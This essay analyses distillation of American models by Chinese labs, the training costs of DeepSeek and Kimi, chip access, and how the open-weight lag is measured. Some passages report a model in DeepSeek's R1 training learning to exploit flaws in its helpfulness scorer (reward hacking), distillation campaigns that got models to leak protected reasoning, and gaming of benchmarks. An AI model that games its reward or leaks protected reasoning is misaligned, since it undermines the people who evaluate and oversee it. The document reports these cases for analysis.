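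Moonshot also collected prompts from its own customers. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that, over ten days, Anthropic watched Moonshot pass nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, return Claude's answers to the customers, and keep at least some of the exchanges for training. This gave Moonshot a free supply of prompts, which is valuable if good prompts are scarce. Because Claude wrote some of the answers, the hosted Kimi service is a poor guide to what Kimi itself can do, though anyone can test the downloaded weights. Moonshot declined to comment.

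In a joint advisory on distillation published on September 8, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and they call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless.

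The agencies write in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions under both names, so the agencies may mean those, but most of the listed models can't have been used to train the original R1. The agencies also say Moonshot used models including gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a license that permits such use.

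They also infer the importance of distillation from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS reasons similarly that spending so much on something that brought little benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is fair evidence that the companies expected to gain, but it doesn't show how much they gained. The White House had judged the gain to be limited in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals, as reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

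### Did Moonshot copy Claude Fable?

The argument intensified when Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched in mid-July 2026. According to The Next Web, he offered no evidence. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers elsewhere objected to the lack of evidence. In September the three agencies repeated the accusation, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

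Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, answered Kratsios with a joke, reported in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. He wrote that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. His dates somewhat understate the time Moonshot had. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* dates Fable 5's release to June, and it must have been on sale before June 12, when Anthropic switched it off worldwide because of the export order. July 1 was probably the date of its return. K3 therefore launched at most about six weeks after Fable first appeared, and Fable was unavailable to outside users for nearly three of those weeks.

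Six weeks is far too short to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It might be long enough to add some Fable answers to the last stages of training, a possibility that Xia's joke leaves out. But Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes early in post-training, before a long process of filtering, generating new data and reinforcement learning. He thinks Fable could still help future models. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, has also expressed doubts. Lambert isn't neutral, since his newsletter, *Interconnects*, lists an open ecosystem of models among his goals, but his argument about timing doesn't depend on that.

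Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models. Even if Moonshot was responsible, the report covers activity up to August, after K3 was released, so the case may have come too late to contribute to K3. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI also found a campaign that got its models to reproduce their protected reasoning, and tied part of it to people associated with Moonshot, without hard evidence. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, which is very late for K3 but early enough for K3.1 Pro.

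Moonshot's formal denial is broader than Xia's. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, quotes the company as attributing K3's advance to its own architecture and not to distillation, and adds that components such as its new attention mechanism and optimizer plainly didn't come from another model's answers. That's true, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can design its own architecture and still train the model on a competitor's outputs.

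The accusation about Fable is therefore weak, but a similar accusation about older Claude models is fairly strong. If Anthropic's attribution is right, Moonshot had been collecting Claude's answers for months before K3 appeared, mostly from older Opus models in the traffic that Moonshot rerouted, and this data could have reached K3 in time. Anthropic's attribution also deserves some caution, because the company sells a competing product and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. How much the data improved K3 is unknown.

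### Following and leading

A student that only imitates has a ceiling, because the imitation loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher, mistakes included. All three students in the AIME table scored below their teachers. Filtering can raise the ceiling somewhat. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40 percent of the time, and the copier asks eight times and keeps only answers that pass a check, it will have a correct solution in

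1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 98 percent

of cases, provided that the attempts are independent. A student trained on those solutions may well beat the teacher's 40 percent on a single try. A copier can also combine several teachers, or continue with reinforcement learning. Filtering still fails on problems that no teacher ever solves, and continuing without a teacher is ordinary research and development, with ordinary costs.

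Distillation can therefore explain how a company stays close behind the leader much better than it can explain how a company takes the lead. In the lag argument's terms, it shortens the time *L* that open-weight models need to match a closed one, but it can't bring forward the date *t* when a model first reaches an ability. Copiers also need chips to train the student and, for some methods, to process the outputs they collect. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, says that a student's ability depends partly on the number of outputs collected and partly on the computing power available to train on them. Anthropic makes the same point in support of export controls.

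Lambert expects distillation from closed models to matter less over time. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The OpenThoughts project found in 2025 that the smaller QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher. If good open-weight models are adequate teachers, blocking a follower's Claude accounts won't slow it much, but someone still has to train the next model that is better than all of these.

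Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to test how much Moonshot depends on training on American models' outputs. American companies tightened their defenses against this copying over the summer of 2026, and Chinese laboratories then released no flagship model for about two months. One commentator reports that many people took the gap as an admission that the laboratories depended on American models. K3.1 Pro came out in October, only three points behind the best closed model on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's widely used index, and another commentator took this as a direct refutation.

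Neither reading is well supported. A two-month gap between flagship models is normal. K3.1 Pro may not refute the theory either, because Moonshot could have trained it on exchanges collected before the defenses improved. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot had 23 million from May to July alone. The defenses were also incomplete. O’Shei (2026) notes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation in 54 percent of the company's own simulated attacks. The rate fell to 0.2 percent only with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results OpenAI published four weeks after K3.1 Pro's launch. On the other hand, Moonshot had greatly increased the computing power it used for post-training, which could explain much of the improvement without any training on another model's outputs. K3.1 Pro does rule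 out the simplest version of the theory, that Chinese progress would stop as soon as American companies began closing accounts.

The clearest evidence would come from training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments could at least show how the benefit of distillation changes with the size of the student model and the amount of reinforcement learning that follows. Moonshot could settle much of the Fable question by letting an auditor examine its training data and the dates on it.

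The teacher's developer can also watermark its model's outputs to make copying detectable. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student trained on text with a hidden statistical pattern picks up detectable traces of it, even when only 5 percent of the training text carried the pattern. Anthropic could mark its answers to suspicious accounts and then test the next Kimi model, whose weights anyone can download. Finding the pattern would be much stronger evidence of copying than a model calling itself Claude. Lambert attributes that habit to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, but a model might also pick it up from the many Claude conversations that people have posted online.

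Patterns in test scores are weaker evidence of copying than they seem. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern if technical skills were easier to copy, but also if Chinese companies spent their limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

An open-weight model that was first to reach some ability would be a more telling sign, since its developer would have had no other model to copy that ability from. K3 may be a small example. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 42 percent on SWE-Marathon, a programming benchmark, against 35 percent for Fable 5. But this is Moonshot's own figure for a single benchmark, and Fable 5 still led on Artificial Analysis's broader index, by 59.9 to 57.1.

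## What the low training costs of DeepSeek and Kimi show

A company that copies another model's answers still has to train its own model. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had spent $5.576 million training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that scored about as well as GPT-4o on many tests. If anyone with a few million dollars can train a model near the frontier, limits on chips can't control who builds the next one, which is the premise that the argument that control is lost was missing. Whether the figure supports this premise depends on what DeepSeek counted and on what developers do with the computing power they save.

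### What DeepSeek counted

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost of training V3 by multiplying the hours the chips spent on each stage by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that has slower connections between chips and that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

DeepSeek later published a similar count for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an early version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours.

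| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: example answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

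These figures are believable for what they cover. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate the computing needed for training from a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Its estimate for V3 is about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Anyone can check the model's size because the weights are public, but outsiders can't verify DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens for the amount of text.

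But the figures cover only a small part of what DeepSeek spent on developing the model. The report excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", the trial runs in which a team changes one component at a time to see what it contributes. It also leaves out salaries, data and any earlier failed runs, though DeepSeek says the final run never had to go back to an earlier point. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the headline figure "misleading" because of such omissions. That is slightly unfair to DeepSeek, which had stated the main omission next to the total.

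The three R1 rows add up to $294,000, which covers only the last step of building a frontier reasoning model. The total leaves out the cost of training V3's base model, which R1 started from, and the cost of DeepSeek's earlier work trying the method on a smaller model with 30 billion weights.

DeepSeek didn't rent the chips either, as Data Center Dynamics points out. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports that the company had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. He cautioned that nobody could be certain of the number, and put the chips' price at about $1 billion. That many chips could have supplied all of V3's chip-hours in 56 hours, or somewhat longer because some of them were less suited to training. DeepSeek presumably used the rest of its capacity for experiments, other models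 and serving customers. The $5.6 million might be enough to repeat V3 from the published recipe, but discovering that recipe would cost far more.

### How DeepSeek saved computing power

V3's largest saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through all the weights. V3 divides most of its weights among many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called a router picks the few experts it scores highest, so the token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. The cost of training depends mainly on how many weights each token uses, while the full set gives the model room to learn more than a 37-billion-weight model could.

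Routers tend to overuse a few experts and leave the rest idle. DeepSeek therefore slightly lowers an expert's score when it is overloaded and slightly raises the score when it is underused.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is dense, so it uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts its training at 30.84 million chip-hours, also about 11 times V3's, for comparable or worse performance. The mixture of experts could therefore account for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

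The gap looks larger in dollars. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites an estimate of $170 million for training the same Llama model, 30 times DeepSeek's figure. But at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, Llama's chip time would cost about $62 million, so much of the apparent thirtyfold saving comes from pricing the chips differently.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where developers had usually used 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and the chips multiply them faster, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. The team used more precise numbers in the steps where this was most likely. It also scheduled the work so that data traveled between machines while the chips were calculating, which helped make up for the H800's slow connections.

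Another method compresses the memory that a model needs for attention, the operation it uses to draw information from earlier text. A standard model stores a long list of numbers for every earlier token. V3 stores a short summary of that list instead. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari et al., 2026), a technical primer from SemiAnalysis, calculates that this cuts the memory per token by a factor of about 43. The saving matters most when the model is running, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, because the model generates many answers during training.

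To train R1, DeepSeek relied on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, the program checks the result or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions or grade the attempts. This works less well for tasks without a checkable answer. When DeepSeek used a second model to score helpfulness, the model being trained learned to exploit flaws in the scoring and got high scores for answers that people would not have preferred.

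### The shock of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Between January 24 and 27, Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1 percent, according to Taboga. V3's training cost had already been public for a month. R1 added strong reasoning and a low price of $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors concluded that if so little computing power could train and run such a model, forecasts of chip demand were too high.

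Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up China's progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. But DeepSeek's own chief executive had described the bans on shipments of advanced chips as the company's problem, saying that "money has never been the problem for us" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*).

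Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve. Matching the leading American models from about a year before should then cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be weaker than those models, by enough to cut the cost roughly in half again, so a cost eight times lower would be "totally normal".

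Amodei's conclusion that V3 was on trend depends on the fourfold rate, which was a guess. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Over ten months, a fourfold yearly fall cuts costs by a factor of 3.2, and the allowance for quality doubles this to 6.3. V3 would then correspond to an older American model costing $35 million, which fits his figure for Sonnet. His own team's 2020 estimate was lower, at a factor of 1.68 a year. It covered only better algorithms, while the fourfold rate includes better hardware, and Amodei had reasons to think that progress had sped up since. But at the 2020 rate, the same calculation gives $17 million, and V3 looks clearly cheaper than the trend.

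Amodei had a stake in this conclusion, since he used the essay to call for tighter export controls. But one part of his argument could later be tested, his prediction that companies would put any savings into training smarter models and spend at least as much as before. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, according to Taboga. Part of that growth came from running models, so it doesn't measure spending on training, but it does show that the forecast that had driven down Nvidia's shares was wrong.

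### How Moonshot built a larger model

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Amodei and many other observers hadn't expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months.

The broad stock indexes fell about as much as they had after R1, but Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent. Other Chinese laboratories fell the most, Z.ai by 35.1 percent and MiniMax by 17.1 percent. Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as a new competitor rather than as evidence that AI needed fewer chips, since Moonshot charged nearly as much as its American rivals and did not advertise a low training cost. He also warns that a wider sell-off in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran make the price movements hard to interpret.

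Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the V3 calculation for K3, because K3's announcement, *Kimi K3*, doesn't give the training cost, the number of chips or the amount of text used. It does report that several changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, so K2's methods would have needed about 2.5 times as much computing power for the same result.

One change is Kimi Delta Attention, which takes less computation than standard attention. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In three of every four attention layers, K3 instead updates a fixed-size memory with each token, and the work grows only in proportion to the length. A fixed-size memory loses some detail, so every fourth layer still compares each token with all earlier ones, using the compressed form of attention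 that DeepSeek developed.

Moonshot also changed how the model's layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its result to a running total, and by the last of K3's 93 layers the early contributions have almost disappeared. Moonshot's Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on groups of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) explains that in Moonshot's experiments, a model with this feature needed 20 percent less training compute to match a standard one, a gain of 1.25 times. If the gains multiply, the remaining factor of two has to come from the new attention, better training and data, and a mixture of experts so sparse that each token uses only 16 of 896 experts. All of these figures come from Moonshot itself.

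Moonshot used the savings to train a much larger model.

| Model | Released | Total weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

K3 uses 3.25 times as many weights per token as K2, so training it on the same text takes about 3.25 times as many calculations. Each calculation also achieves more. Researchers capture both effects in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. For K3 it comes to about

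3.25 × 2.5 ≈ 8 times

that of K2, if both models learned from equal amounts of text. K2 learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3 learned from more, as seems likely for a larger model, the increase was greater still.

Moonshot deliberately scaled up pre-training. In its technical report, summarized in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that open-weight developers had been refining post-training while their base models stayed at around a trillion weights. It expected the gap to the best closed models to keep widening unless these developers also scaled up pre-training. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in 2026 that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (quoted by Gordon in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). The company treated efficiency as a way to get more out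 of scarce chips, and it later used more chips as well.

### Which chips trained K3

The best-supported account of K3's hardware is a Bloomberg report summarized by The Next Web. Moonshot trained the model on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several sources identified the chips as H200s, the most powerful of the Hopper generation. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but didn't deny the arrangement, and wouldn't say which chips it had supplied. The chips' location is also unclear.

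At DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of that size would cost $960,000 a day. It could supply all the chip-hours used to train V3 in less than six days. Running it for two months would cost about $58 million, ten times V3's headline figure. Moonshot hasn't said how long the training took, so these figures indicate only the scale of the resources.

It is disputed whether Moonshot also used Blackwell chips, the newer generation that the United States bars Nvidia from selling to Chinese companies. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes a post in which Kratsios, the White House adviser, accuses the company of acquiring servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The word "likely" shows that he was not certain what the chips were for. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

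Unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Blackwell servers at two Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Neither company had enough servers, so Moonshot had to link servers in different data centers. Separately, a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company could get access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. The person did not say whether Moonshot rented the chips, which was generally legal at the time, or bought them, which would break American rules.

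In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with Blackwell B300 chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covers 256 chips, about 1 percent of the reported Alibaba cluster. Even if the documents are authentic, they explain little about how Moonshot trained K3.

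It therefore seems likely that Moonshot had some access to Blackwell chips, but an illegal purchase and a large role for the chips in K3's training remain allegations. In every account, Moonshot used a large stock of advanced Nvidia chips, which matters more for the argument about compute. Even so, soon after the launch it had too little capacity to serve K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that the company wanted more Blackwells for a significantly larger successor. According to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, it later dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell access in Indonesia after the United States announced a rule against such remote use. The contract would have cost 27 times as much as V3's headline figure.

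### LongCat and Chinese chips

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, launched LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, in June 2026. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022, when the United States introduced its sweeping chip controls.

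LongCat is evidence about who can supply computing power, but it doesn't show how much a frontier model needs. Having many weights doesn't make a model strong. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that a researcher at a major Chinese technology company thought training frontier models on domestic chips was still difficult or impossible. The researcher said the chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's and buyers had to wait several months for them. But if Meituan's account is right, American export controls can no longer stop Chinese companies from training very large models, and the controls will constrain frontier training less as domestic chips improve.

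### Cheaper training and the frontier

Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. They would break the link between compute and capability only if having more chips no longer helped a developer build a better model. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has provided evidence of that. V3's training hours fit the standard scaling formulas, and Moonshot put its efficiency gains into a model that needed more calculations than its last one. At release, V3 roughly matched existing closed models, and K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases, better methods lowered the cost of reaching a level that other developers had already reached, though only very recently in K3's case.

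The argument that skill can replace much of the compute is a better objection than the claim that compute no longer matters. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued after K3's release that a small laboratory with good judgment can greatly reduce the computing power needed to make a frontier model, even if it can't afford to serve one. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Its founder, Dylan Patel, then conceded that Moonshot's talent and research had made up for much of the deficit, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. If skill can replace a large share of the chips, an advantage in chips gives a smaller lead than its owners expect. The size of that share is unknown because neither Moonshot nor Anthropic has published the training compute of its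 model. Some of the skill is also described in published papers, which the leading laboratories can use too.

Falling costs are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to keep a particular ability scarce. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold fall each year, a level of capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years. A limit that applies only to very large training runs would no longer cover it. For a threshold capability such as help with making pathogens, falling costs could end control even if no laboratory leaked its weights, sold access to its model or released it openly.

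## How far behind the frontier open-weight models are

DeepSeek and Moonshot each matched a level that closed models had already reached. The lag is counted in days, starting when the first closed model with at least the same score went on public sale and ending when the open model's weights came out.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged behind closed models. It uses the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis built to compare models released years apart. Kimi scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on about September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, about 64 days later.

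By December 3 the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The best open-weight score stays the same until somebody publishes a better model, so the lag grows by a day every day and then drops suddenly. Figures taken on release day therefore show open-weight models at their closest to the frontier. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, its lag would have reached about 194 days just before K3.1 Pro replaced it, and would have averaged nearly five months.

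EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi took 93 days to reach the American model's level, but Kimi's weights were already public for the last 29 of those days.

The calculation also measures only how old Kimi's level of ability is, not how long Claude Fable 5.2, which led on December 3 with a score of 368, will go unmatched. Nobody can know that until an open-weight model matches it. For an older model, we can work out an upper limit. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, and K3.1 Pro had passed its score by November 4, so people who rely on downloadable models waited at most 148 days for that level. That could be more than twice the 64 days in the headline figure. The *L* in the argument that control is lost is this wait between a frontier model's release and the first open-weight model to match it.

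### Estimates from two months to ten

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, using only the 23 open-weight models that beat every earlier open model. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), first estimated an average lag of three months. Its newer estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four months.

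Another comparison, made before Kimi K3 came out, covers 17 benchmarks. For most of them, it sets score thresholds five percentage points apart and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. It puts the lag at four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history into eras and ask how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has its own estimates. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July.

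| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2.3 |
| | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.1 |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.1 |
| | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 5.7 |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (widest) | 9.8 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (narrowest) | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | Average, earlier estimate | 3 |
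| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| 17 benchmarks | Public questions | 4 to 6 |
| | Private questions | 8 to 10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | o1-preview to the May 2025 version of R1 | 8.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |

Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model, and its place in the table shows how far the general figure depends on Chinese companies.

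The sources disagree even on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. yaroslavvb finds that it has narrowed greatly since 2024, while the comparison of 17 benchmarks finds that it has grown since January 2025, on both public and private tests. Cloutier and colleagues see the catch-up time halving with each era, but that trend has only three data points, and the last depends on which model began the current era. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it the first model to work reliably as an agent, carrying out long tasks on its own. If the era began instead with GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 6, well short of halving.

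### How one model can be two months behind and eight months behind

DeepSeek V4 Pro is in the table twice. It was 2.2 months behind the frontier by yaroslavvb's measure, closer than any earlier open-weight model. It was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old, by CAISI's measure. DeepSeek's own published results showed it level with models about two months old.

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

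*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. A model that solves half of a hard set of tasks therefore gets a higher ability score than one that solves half of an easy set. Models do not all need to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar way of combining many benchmarks into one scale, and Artificial Analysis also uses item response theory for its Progress Index.

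On CAISI's scale, every 400 points raises a model's odds of solving a task tenfold. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The individual tests show where that difference comes from.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
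| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

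The mathematics test hardly separates the models because they all get nearly everything right. Researchers call such a test saturated. It can't measure how much better a newer model is, so an older or weaker one appears to have caught up. In CAISI's later report, GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, by 97.8 percent to 95.0 percent on another mathematics test, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1.

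Leaked test questions can have the same effect. Public questions and answers circulate online, and a model may learn some of them in pre-training even if nobody intends it. Developers can also train for a test without seeing its answers. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can easily build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and use them in reinforcement learning. Closed developers can do this too, so it shortens the measured lag only if open developers do it more.

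But leakage doesn't explain everything in the table, because V4 Pro also does badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. DeepSeek had not reported results for that benchmark, and perhaps had not trained with such tasks in mind. The comparison of 17 benchmarks has a related problem, because its private and public tests measure different skills. All three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so some of the extra four months may reflect weaker reasoning rather than leakage.

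Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run a Chinese developer's open-weight model through another hosting company to keep the questions from the developer, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. They usually have to test a closed model on its developer's own service and rely on the developer's promise to keep the questions secret. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on chips it rented and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA result.

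CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since the president's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models as part of American competition with China, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. Its eight-month figure is also more relevant than the two-month figure to how well V4 Pro handles unfamiliar work, because it is based partly on tests that DeepSeek hadn't prepared for or reported.

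### How Kimi fell nine points in four days

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when it appeared on October 23, behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight or soon-to-be-open model had scored so high relative to the frontier before. In December, EconoTimes gave Kimi 46 to 47 points and put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

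Nearly all of this change happened on October 27, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions, while Kimi dropped to 46. In the new version, tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60 percent of the score. One addition, FrontierCode 2.0, grades a change to a program by whether the program's maintainers would accept it, whereas an ordinary coding test mostly checks whether the program runs.

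When the index changed versions, Kimi went from two points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon to four points behind. Kimi may have been trained on the old tests, but the new version also measures different skills, and the totals can't separate the two effects. Kimi still nearly matched Argon, a leading American model, on at least one private test. It scored 25.5 percent on FrontierCode and Argon scored 25.7, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

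An earlier revision had a similar effect. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60 in April. In June the firm introduced version 4.1, which replaced some old tasks with longer, harder ones. The same models then scored 43 and 55, doubling the gap from 6 points to 12. Changes in the headline gap between versions therefore partly reflect changes in the tests.

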